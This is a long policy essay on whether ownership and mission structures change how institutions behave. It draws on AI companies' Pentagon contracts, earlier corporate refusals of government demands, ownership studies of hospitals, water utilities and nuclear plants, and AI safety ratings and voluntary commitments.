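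By May 1, eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, had agreed to supply the Defense Department's classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two months later, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards.

### Does corporate structure explain the difference?

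Ofer Eldar, a law professor at Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School think it does, at least in part. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they distinguish two kinds of company under nonprofit control. A *socially oriented for-profit* exists to carry out a mission through its own business. Their example is Anthropic, whose purpose is to develop AI safely and whose trust governs the company without taking any profit. An *income-generating for-profit* earns money that a charitable parent spends on good causes, as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg do for the foundations that control them. Eldar and Ørberg argue that OpenAI moved from the first kind to the second when it restructured in 2025.

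The difference affects how a board can justify a controversial contract. OpenAI's directors can describe Pentagon revenue as money for curing diseases, but Anthropic's directors have no charity to fund, so they must defend the contract as safe AI development or turn it down. On this account, Anthropic loses revenue and influence because its structure leaves it less room to compromise.

This explanation fits what the two companies did, but it was made after the event, and the dates weaken it. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024 and took its first $200 million Pentagon award in July 2025. It did both before its restructuring, while it still had profit caps and was, in Eldar and Ørberg's terms, a socially oriented company.

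The money is also too small to have swayed the OpenAI Foundation. Even if the whole award of $100 million a year were profit and OpenAI paid all of it to shareholders, the Foundation's 26% stake would bring it $26 million a year, about a thousandth of the $25 billion it has promised to give away. Future government work could be worth far more, but any company would want that work, whoever owned the company. Google and xAI had no charitable parent and accepted looser terms than OpenAI did. The theory is therefore most useful for explaining why Anthropic acted differently, which means it relies on evidence from one company.

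Leadership explains Anthropic's refusal about as well. Its founders had left OpenAI, and the two prohibitions were in its government terms from 2024, well before its trust could elect a majority of the board. Amodei conducted the negotiations, and there is no public evidence that the trustees told him what to do. Musk controls xAI, so he could accept the Pentagon's terms without persuading anyone else.

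Commercial position matters too. Anthropic sold mostly to businesses and already held the classified work, whereas its rivals could gain that work by agreeing. Google, which signed two months after the order, could also tell its staff that refusing the standard term carried serious legal and business risks, which the punishment of Anthropic had created. Structure, leadership and commercial position all favoured refusal at Anthropic, so the episode does not show how much each mattered. A change of chief executive under the same trust, followed by another demand from the state, would come closer to a test.

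### Earlier refusals

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people. The FBI wanted new software that would stop the phone from erasing itself after ten wrong passcodes and let a computer try thousands of them. Apple estimated that six to ten employees could write it in two to four weeks, a small effort for the company, but refused because the same method could open other phones and governments would keep asking for it.

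Prosecutors attributed Apple's refusal to "its business model and public brand marketing strategy". They meant this as a criticism, but it also describes how profit can protect people. Apple's customers were the people whose phones the software would have exposed, and they paid extra for security. In a Pew survey that month, however, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. The day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had offered a way in, and a week later it dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not consulted all of its own specialists and their suppliers before prosecutors went to court.

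Telephone companies faced a similar choice in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked them for customers' call records without a court order. Joseph Nacchio, who ran Qwest, refused, and his lawyer said the company kept refusing until Nacchio left in June 2002. *USA Today*, which revealed the programme in 2006, reported that the agency had hinted that Qwest might lose future classified work. Nacchio later claimed, while defending himself against insider trading charges, that Qwest did lose a contract. A jury convicted him, and no court confirmed his claim about the contract.

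AT&T cooperated with the NSA. Mark Klein, a retired technician, disclosed in 2006 that the company had copied internet traffic into a secret room in San Francisco for the agency. Customers sued, and a judge allowed the case to go ahead, but Congress ended it in 2008 by giving the companies retroactive immunity. Market pressure cannot work on conduct that the state and the company both keep secret. For more than four years, customers did not know that AT&T was helping the agency or that Qwest had refused, so they could not switch companies in response.

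At Google the pressure came from staff. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. When it negotiated its classified deal a year later, about a thousand employees objected, but the company went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

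Google kept some limits. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It seems to distinguish building a weapon from supplying a general model that others might use in one.

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. In September Microsoft announced that an inquiry had supported parts of the report and that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The inquiry relied on Microsoft's own business records because the company's privacy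 commitments prevented it from looking at the unit's data. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

| Refusal | Cost to the company | Main source of pressure | How long it held | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
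| Qwest, 2001 | Possibly classified contracts | NSA, for compliance | At least until June 2002 | Used other companies' records |
| Apple, 2016 | Legal fees and public criticism | Court order, for compliance; customers' wish for security, against it | Six weeks, until the government withdrew | Paid an outsider to open the phone |
| Google, 2018 | A small contract and hopes of larger ones | Staff, for refusal | Almost seven years for the weapons pledge | Hired other contractors |
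| Microsoft, 2025 | Part of one customer's business | Journalists and staff, for refusal | No reversal announced by the end of 2025 | Reportedly planned to use a rival's cloud |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Billions of dollars, by its own estimate | Pentagon and president, for compliance | Still in force in autumn 2026 | Switched to rivals' models |

Companies that quietly comply seldom become famous, so these famous cases can show when refusal is possible but not how common it is.

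### When a refusal protects anyone

Apple had the easiest choice because the people it protected were its customers. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded were not Microsoft's customers under that contract, so the company considered their interests only after journalists and employees put pressure on it. Americans who object to mass surveillance fall somewhere between, since many of them use ChatGPT and could hurt OpenAI within days by cancelling. That pressure led to a better surveillance clause. No comparable boycott followed Google's weaker terms two months later. A Google researcher told Nolan that the company seemed to hope people had moved on.

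The public benefit of a refusal also depends on what the company withholds. Only Qwest held the records of calls between its own customers, so when it refused, the NSA could not get them from a rival and its database was incomplete. If a company withholds a language model, however, the state can buy another that does much the same job, so the refusal protects people only until the state switches.

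The Defence Department took about seven months to switch from Claude to other models. Defence officials had told Axios in February that replacing it would be very difficult. After the order, the armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic did not prohibit this use as long as people made the decisions. Emil Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

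The next refusal will probably delay the department for less time. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, because the lead changes hands so often. Using several is a sensible way to buy software, but it also lets the department almost immediately drop a supplier that objects to a particular use. When several interchangeable models are on the same network, only the least restrictive supplier's limits matter. xAI had accepted all lawful uses before the ultimatum to Anthropic, so even a joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have left the department with a willing seller, though perhaps a less capable model.

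Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that Anthropic resisted more forcefully than any large AI company had before, but argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Google's history supports the point. The company gave up Maven under pressure from its staff, but later signed the most permissive contract that outside lawyers had seen. A defender of companies could reply that legislatures had set no such limits by 2026, and that a few months' delay gives them a chance to act, though the delay helps only if they do.

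### Advising the state and choosing its leaders

Companies also try to shape what the state will ask of them. The contracts that The Intercept obtained required all four developers, including Anthropic, to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, comment on its plans for adopting the technology and forecast the risks of their own future products. Google was also to lead seminars on the responsible use of AI. The department has good reason to want this advice, because the developers know the most about what their next models will do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own products, and called for independent assessment. The arrangement differs from Stigler's theory of capture, in which an industry acquires its regulator through politics, because here the department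 was a customer that hired the companies to teach it.

Lobbying is the more familiar way for companies to steer the state. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying the US federal government, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta has many interests besides AI, so the trend at OpenAI and Anthropic is a better guide to AI lobbying. OpenAI spent almost seven times as much as in 2023, and Anthropic more than twice as much.

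These sums are small compared with the money for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws, and supports candidates of both parties who agree. Meta set aside a further $65 million, mainly for state races.

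On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports candidates who favour safety and transparency rules for AI developers, and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger rules.

Both sides backed winners in early primaries. In North Carolina in March, a group linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly held off a challenger from the left. In Illinois two weeks later, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his.

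Each side's money may serve both its own interests and the public's. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many small AI companies, for which fifty different state laws could be a burden. Anthropic already publishes much of what a transparency law would demand, so such a law would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. Public First Action also supports limits on exporting advanced chips, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These policies may still be good ones. But Anthropic is seeking political power when it spends $20 million to help choose the legislators who will regulate it, whatever its motive, and so are its opponents with their larger sums.

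This difference comes from election law as well as from how the institutions behave. A US charity may not support or oppose candidates, and a government department may not spend public money on campaigns. A company may give unlimited amounts to a super PAC unless it is a federal contractor, as the developers with Pentagon contracts are. Executives of those developers may still give unlimited amounts as individuals. OpenAI's president could therefore lawfully have donated to the super PAC Leading the Future, although the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, could not.

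## Evidence from hospitals, utilities and other sectors

The AI industry is too small and too young to show whether ownership by itself changes conduct. But thousands of hospitals, power plants and water utilities do the same work under public, nonprofit and for-profit owners, and some have changed owners. They allow us to compare institutions that have different structures but face similar choices, which is necessary to test the strong version of the claim.

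### When one public body regulates another

US clean air and drinking water laws apply to both government and private facilities, so *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) could compare how often each kind breaks them. The study covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. It adjusts for each facility's past record, its state, and local poverty and income.

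| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean air violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Missed or late water tests and reports | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
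| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Most facilities of both kinds complied in most years, so the 20% gap in high-priority violations amounts to only about one percentage point. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro count the other two gaps as support because they had data on nearly every facility. But chance also affects which violators a regulator punishes, so those gaps could still be due to chance. When they widened the clean air comparison to all types of facility, the gap in compliance was no longer significant.

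Their explanation is mainly about funding, enforcement and political influence, and has little to do with ambition. The manager of a town's power plant needs politicians to approve higher charges before buying a filter, while a private owner can pass the cost on to customers more easily. A fine on a public body takes money from the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

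The dam is the closest example of a public body pursuing power, since its owner used its political position to escape a law that bound everyone else. Most of the public facilities in the data were much more modest, with local governments owning 302 of the 346 public power plants and about 95% of the public water utilities. The study therefore suggests that governments are poor at policing one another, but it provides little evidence about whether public bodies want more power than they have.

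### Water companies and the tests they miss

Later research on drinking water has partly contradicted these results. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) followed about 318,000 American water systems, including very small ones, from 1988 to 2017. Each year, for every 1,000 systems, publicly owned systems had roughly 5 to 10 more violations of contaminant limits than privately owned ones, but 85 to 95 fewer missed tests and reports. In Virginia, *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas* found that missed tests and reports were 90% more likely under private owners, but found no link between ownership and health violations.

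An owner who suspects contamination may prefer to miss a test. Cleaning the water can require new pipes or treatment equipment, while the penalty for a missed test is often just an order to submit the sample. Fu and colleagues noticed in the official records that many private systems never submitted the samples they had missed. Some of those systems' violations may therefore have gone undetected, so they did not conclude that public water was less safe. All such comparisons also rely on a federal database that contains inaccurate information about who owns each system, according to *Private Water Utilities*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

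Following the same system before and after a sale avoids some of these difficulties. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) compared 49 municipal systems in Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Pennsylvania that private companies bought between 2001 and 2022 with similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, a system had about 1.4 fewer violations a year. Most of the improvement was in testing and reporting, and the fall in health violations disappeared in some versions of the analysis. But in laboratory results, an index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and an index of those that pose an immediate danger fell by 30%.

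These buyers had an unusual reason to invest, because state commissions set their prices so that they earn a return on the capital they put in. A new treatment plant is therefore a source of profit, and customers pay for it. In Pennsylvania in 2020, 4,000 gallons a month cost an average of $62.62 from a private system and $35.77 from a municipal one, though Sorensen Montoya could not establish how much of that difference privatisation had caused.

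The buyers were also often large companies with specialist staff, whereas a typical private system in the national data is tiny and may belong to a motel or a petrol station. This difference in size may explain why private systems missed more tests in one study and fewer in the other, although Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at systems serving residents year-round.

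### Nuclear plants under stronger profit incentives

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors with new owners, although these events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Output also rose. Hausman thinks both changes happened because a plant selling at market prices loses money whenever it stops. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of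 an unplanned shutdown costs its owner $960,000 in sales. This gives owners a reason to improve maintenance, which prevents accidents as well as shutdowns.

The improvement has not held up well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected errors in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect. It was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or looked only at the years before 2008. Still, stronger profit incentives did no visible harm, contrary to what some might expect.

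These data cannot show whether the risk of a catastrophe changed. Suppose the annual chance of a major accident at each of 50 reactors doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The chance of at least one accident over ten years would rise only from about 5% to about 10%, so in either case there would most likely be none. Hausman makes the general point and adds that the result depends on a strict regulator able to close unsafe plants, because owners would not have to pay for the full damage of a disaster. An owner about to close a plant for good would also have less reason to repair it.

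### Patients who cannot judge their care

Hansmann's theory predicts that nonprofits will treat people better when buyers cannot judge quality, and health care is a natural test. Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, screened nearly 6,000 references and found nine systematic reviews good enough to use. According to the summary of their findings in *Comparing public and private providers*, a later review of European hospitals, for-profit providers had higher death rates and received higher payments than nonprofits. Neither kind differed clearly from public providers.

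The difference in death rates between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals is too small for a patient to notice when choosing a hospital. A 2002 meta-analysis by P. J. Devereaux and colleagues in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* pooled 15 American studies covering 38 million patients. It estimated that the risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals, or 20 more deaths for every 1,000 that would occur in nonprofits.

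Newer American studies have mixed results. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, against 54% at nonprofits. But *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals, 6.26% against 6.53%, before adjusting for how ill the patients were. For-profit hospitals also spent about $4,300 less on each first stay, and more of their patients had to return within 30 days.

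Nursing homes show a larger gap. Their residents are often too frail to complain or move, and many have relatives who seldom visit. Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies for the *British Medical Journal* in 2009. Every significant difference in quality favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, a more recent Australian study, found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in large cities and a 17% higher risk in the surrounding regions. Residents of the two kinds of home went to emergency departments about equally often.

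Some older studies found the opposite. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes one from Illinois in which for-profit homes had 3% fewer deaths. The Illinois researchers counted only deaths inside the homes, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital, so the lower figure may not mean that residents lived longer.

Private equity funds, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years, have particularly strong reasons to cut costs. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied American nursing homes that such funds had bought. Comparing death rates directly would mislead, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase. The researchers instead relied on distance, because people tend to choose a home near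 where they live regardless of their health. By this method, they found that private equity ownership raised short-stay patients' risk of death by about 11%. The homes also cut nursing staff. Most American nursing homes were already for-profit, so the harm came from a particular kind of profit-seeking owner and not from profit alone.

Research on hospitals partly supports this. Kannan, Bruch and Song reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023 that after private equity funds bought hospitals, patients there had about 25% more falls, infections and other hospital-acquired complications. Deaths did not rise, perhaps because the hospitals too admitted healthier patients.

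### Where ownership mattered less

Kidney dialysis is an exception. Early national data linked for-profit clinics to more deaths, but *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar death rates among Americans who began treatment between 1998 and 2003. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* (2014) found that, among 400,000 patients, those at nonprofit clinics had about 5% fewer hospital admissions, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis.

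Dialysis is a standard treatment, and blood tests show how well it works, so clinics have less room to cut quality unnoticed. For-profit clinics did better on some of the tests. But they also raised some patients' haemoglobin above the recommended level, at a time when the government health programme Medicare paid for anaemia drugs by the dose. They had fewer patients on the waiting list for a transplant, which usually frees a patient from dialysis and ends the clinic's income from that patient. Sicker or poorer patients might explain part of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if clinics concentrated on the results that earned them money.

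Official ratings can mislead for the same reason. In *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) followed 294 American agencies that send nurses and therapists to patients' homes. The agencies' star ratings rose after a change of owner, especially when a for-profit owner replaced a nonprofit or public one. But patients went to hospital as often as before, staffing fell and Medicare paid more per patient. The ratings rely partly on assessments that the agencies themselves submit, whereas hospital visits appear in insurance claims.

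Other research suggests that nonprofit managers are no more generous than company managers. In 1990 California began to pay large extra sums to hospitals that treated many poor patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) found that nonprofit hospitals responded just as for-profit ones did, by attracting the poor patients who had become profitable. Public hospitals behaved differently because they had a soft budget constraint, meaning that the local governments that owned them covered their losses. When the new money arrived, those governments cut their own contributions. *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that such programmes failed to improve poor people's health because of this arrangement.

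Duggan's finding is compatible with lower death rates in nonprofits. California openly paid hospitals for something it could count, so managers of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals alike had a reason to provide it. The nondistribution constraint should matter more for things nobody measures, such as how quickly a nurse answers a call.

Public hospitals serve people whom private owners would rather avoid. Duggan and other researchers studied public hospitals that had passed to private owners, both nonprofit and for-profit. According to *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, these hospitals admitted 8.5% fewer patients after the change and cut full-time staff by 8%. If most of the lost patients were poor, a study of only the quality of care for those still admitted would miss the main harm.

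### Companies that belong to foundations

Charitable foundations control several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, whose foundation holds about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. These companies are the closest established parallel to OpenAI, and Danish researchers have decades of data on them.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. An earlier study by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed foundation-owned companies performed no worse financially than their peers. The Danish record gives little support to critics of mission structures, who often assume that a company without profit-minded owners will waste money. But founders are more likely to leave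 a company to a foundation if it is already successful, so some of these companies might have lasted just as long under other owners.

There is less evidence on social conduct. Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour*, found that foundation-owned companies had better reputations and kept their employees longer. But a company that treats its staff well may still treat others badly, and its reputation may not match its conduct. In 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years, after it had paid for weight-loss courses for health professionals without making its role clear.

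Hansmann and Thomsen also found, in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), that companies earned more when the foundation that owned them was more separate from their management, for instance because the two had few directors in common. A separate board can judge managers without having to defend its own decisions. OpenAI's two boards have mostly the same members. The Danish study measured profit rather than safety, but directors face the same difficulty when they judge a release they have already approved in their other role.

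In late 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out seven of the company's directors, including the chair, and the foundation's own chair took over the board. The foundation wanted the company to respond faster to competition in the American market for weight-loss drugs. A foundation can thus push for speed as hard as any investor, at least when its wealth depends on one company.

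### What carries over to AI

Ownership usually made a modest difference in these sectors, and which type did better depended on the circumstances. For-profit ownership did the most harm in nursing homes, where residents could neither judge the care nor easily leave. It did no visible harm in nuclear plants, where owners lost money whenever something went wrong. The problems with public ownership were clearest where one public body had to punish another.

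| Sector | Who suffers from poor safety | What outsiders can measure | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Residents | Deaths and staffing | State inspectors |
| Water utilities | Customers with no other supplier | Contaminants, if the utility tests for them | State regulators |
| Nuclear plants | Neighbours and workers | Shutdowns and fires, but not the risk of disaster | A federal regulator |
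| AI developers | Users and strangers | No agreed measure of danger | Mainly the developer |

AI developers resemble nursing homes in that their customers cannot judge safety. But unsafe nursing homes harm the people they serve, so studies of their patients reveal little about how companies treat outsiders. The clean air research is more relevant because pollution harms everyone nearby. It found that private plants complied slightly better than public ones, but under a law that already set limits and provided for inspections, so it cannot show what private owners would do without that law.

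The nuclear result is the most encouraging for defenders of profit, but it applies least well to AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every American reactor and can order it to shut, so safety problems can lead to lost sales. No American agency licenses AI models this way. An AI developer might also lose customers to a newer model during a long round of testing, whereas a reactor's owner can usually sell all the power it makes and does not lose customers to a newer design while the reactor is closed for maintenance.

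The speed of AI development also makes it hard to study developers over time. Hausman could compare reactors over many years because the technology hardly changed. Over ten years of collecting data on AI developers, the models that caused the early incidents would become obsolete, and several of the companies might change their legal form.

The lack of an agreed measure may be the most serious difference. Researchers found the harm in nursing homes because they could count deaths, and they could doubt home health agencies' star ratings because they could check them against hospital visits. AI developers choose many of their own safety tests and often run them. If water companies skip tests that might reveal an expensive problem, an AI developer of any legal form could too. A good safety score would then be weak evidence unless someone independent could check it.

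The finding about governments regulating one another applies most directly when the state uses AI itself. A regulator that hesitates to fine a town's water utility will probably hesitate more to penalise a defence department with powerful allies in Congress. However, Konisky and Teodoro traced much of the law-breaking to public managers who could not raise money, a problem the Pentagon seldom has. If its use of AI is not effectively controlled, secrecy and political protection are more likely causes than a tight budget.

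## Whether AI companies with mission structures behave differently

There is no agreed measure of how dangerous AI is, but several organisations grade AI developers on their safety practices. If a mission guardian changes how a company behaves, Anthropic and OpenAI should score better than developers without one. They usually do, but partly because some graders give credit for the guardian itself.

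### The AI Safety Index with and without company structure

The most detailed recent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent each a survey. It sorted the results into 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, both failing grades.

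Company structure is one of the 37 indicators. It belongs to the governance and accountability area, alongside three indicators on whistleblowing, and covers whether enforceable commitments put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic therefore gets credit for having its trust, whatever the trust does, so citing that credit as proof that trusts work would be circular. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, so nobody can remove this one's effect exactly, and the table leaves out the whole governance area instead. The table uses the published letter grades, which give slightly lower averages than the official scores, probably because of rounding.

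| Company | Mission guardian | All six areas | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.55 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | No | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| xAI | No | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The order stays the same, but OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only 0.12 points, while DeepMind leads Meta by 1.00. Neither DeepMind nor Meta has a guardian, so something else must explain the larger gap.

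Leaving out one area may not remove all the influence of structure. Every reviewer received the full file of evidence, and a reviewer who admired Anthropic's trust might have read the company's safety policy more kindly. The file also contained old information. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as a benefit corporation, 14 months after xAI had given up that status. The 2026 file repeated a year-old description of Anthropic's trust as gaining its majority in stages, although the trust had held the right to elect a majority since February. Bias could also have worked against Anthropic, because it was the only company whose military work the reviewers explicitly weighed.

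The Index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and answering it is one of the Index's indicators. Rankings can also change a lot without any change in guardianship. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. SpaceX had bought xAI, and for the first time xAI had not returned the survey.

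Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with guardians, both publish their whistleblowing policies, which none of the other seven companies does. But the reviewers' comments show differences between the two. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers found OpenAI, like Google DeepMind, more hostile to safety legislation than Anthropic was. OpenAI opposed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

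Existential safety, the area closest to Anthropic's and OpenAI's missions, covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Both companies received a D+ in this area, and DeepMind received a D. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in the previous edition.

### Two other ratings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which set out how each company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The study assessed only these written policies, rating each from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, ahead of Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%.

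A quarter of this score is for risk governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Without that quarter, OpenAI scores 33%, Anthropic 29%, and Meta and DeepMind 23% each. The two companies with guardians stay ahead, and their lead over DeepMind is clearer than in the Index. Some circularity remains, because Anthropic earned credit outside the governance quarter for promising to share test results with its trust.

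These scores measure promises, which a company may not keep. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its safety tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Stelling and colleagues also scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company weakened it in February 2026.

Companies with mission structures are not unusually open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of about 41 points out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. IBM, an ordinary for-profit company, scored 95, and the top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have mission structures, were in a middle group with Google, Meta and DeepSeek that averaged 36. Disclosure does not make a model safe, since a dangerous model can be well documented. Still, a company that took its duty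 to the public unusually seriously might be expected to disclose more.

### Which promises the companies kept

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no questions and accepts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A "no" can therefore mean that a company kept its promise but had not published evidence of it.

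| Company | Questions answered "yes" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 20 each | 66.7% |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

The average for all 16 companies was 53%. Two researchers scored every question separately and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about seven per company. Although they settled these disagreements with their co-authors, OpenAI's lead of two answers over Google is too small to mean much. Inflection, which is also a public benefit corporation but has no guardian, did poorly. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, predicted the scores better than legal form did, as its six members took the top six places.

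Different companies did better on different questions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models, and only they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments. But only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

These results are now old, and the newer counts each cover a single promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 had done so and six, again including Inflection, had not.

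The more important promise was to stop if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned it by July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Stuart Russell, one of the Index's reviewers, told the institute that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Two of the four companies have mission guardians and two do not, so having a guardian made no visible difference to whether companies kept the promise that could have cost them most.

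### Anthropic's revision of its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training if it could not make more capable models safe enough. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sets out the company's reasoning. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. It turned some of its stricter requirements, including a high standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

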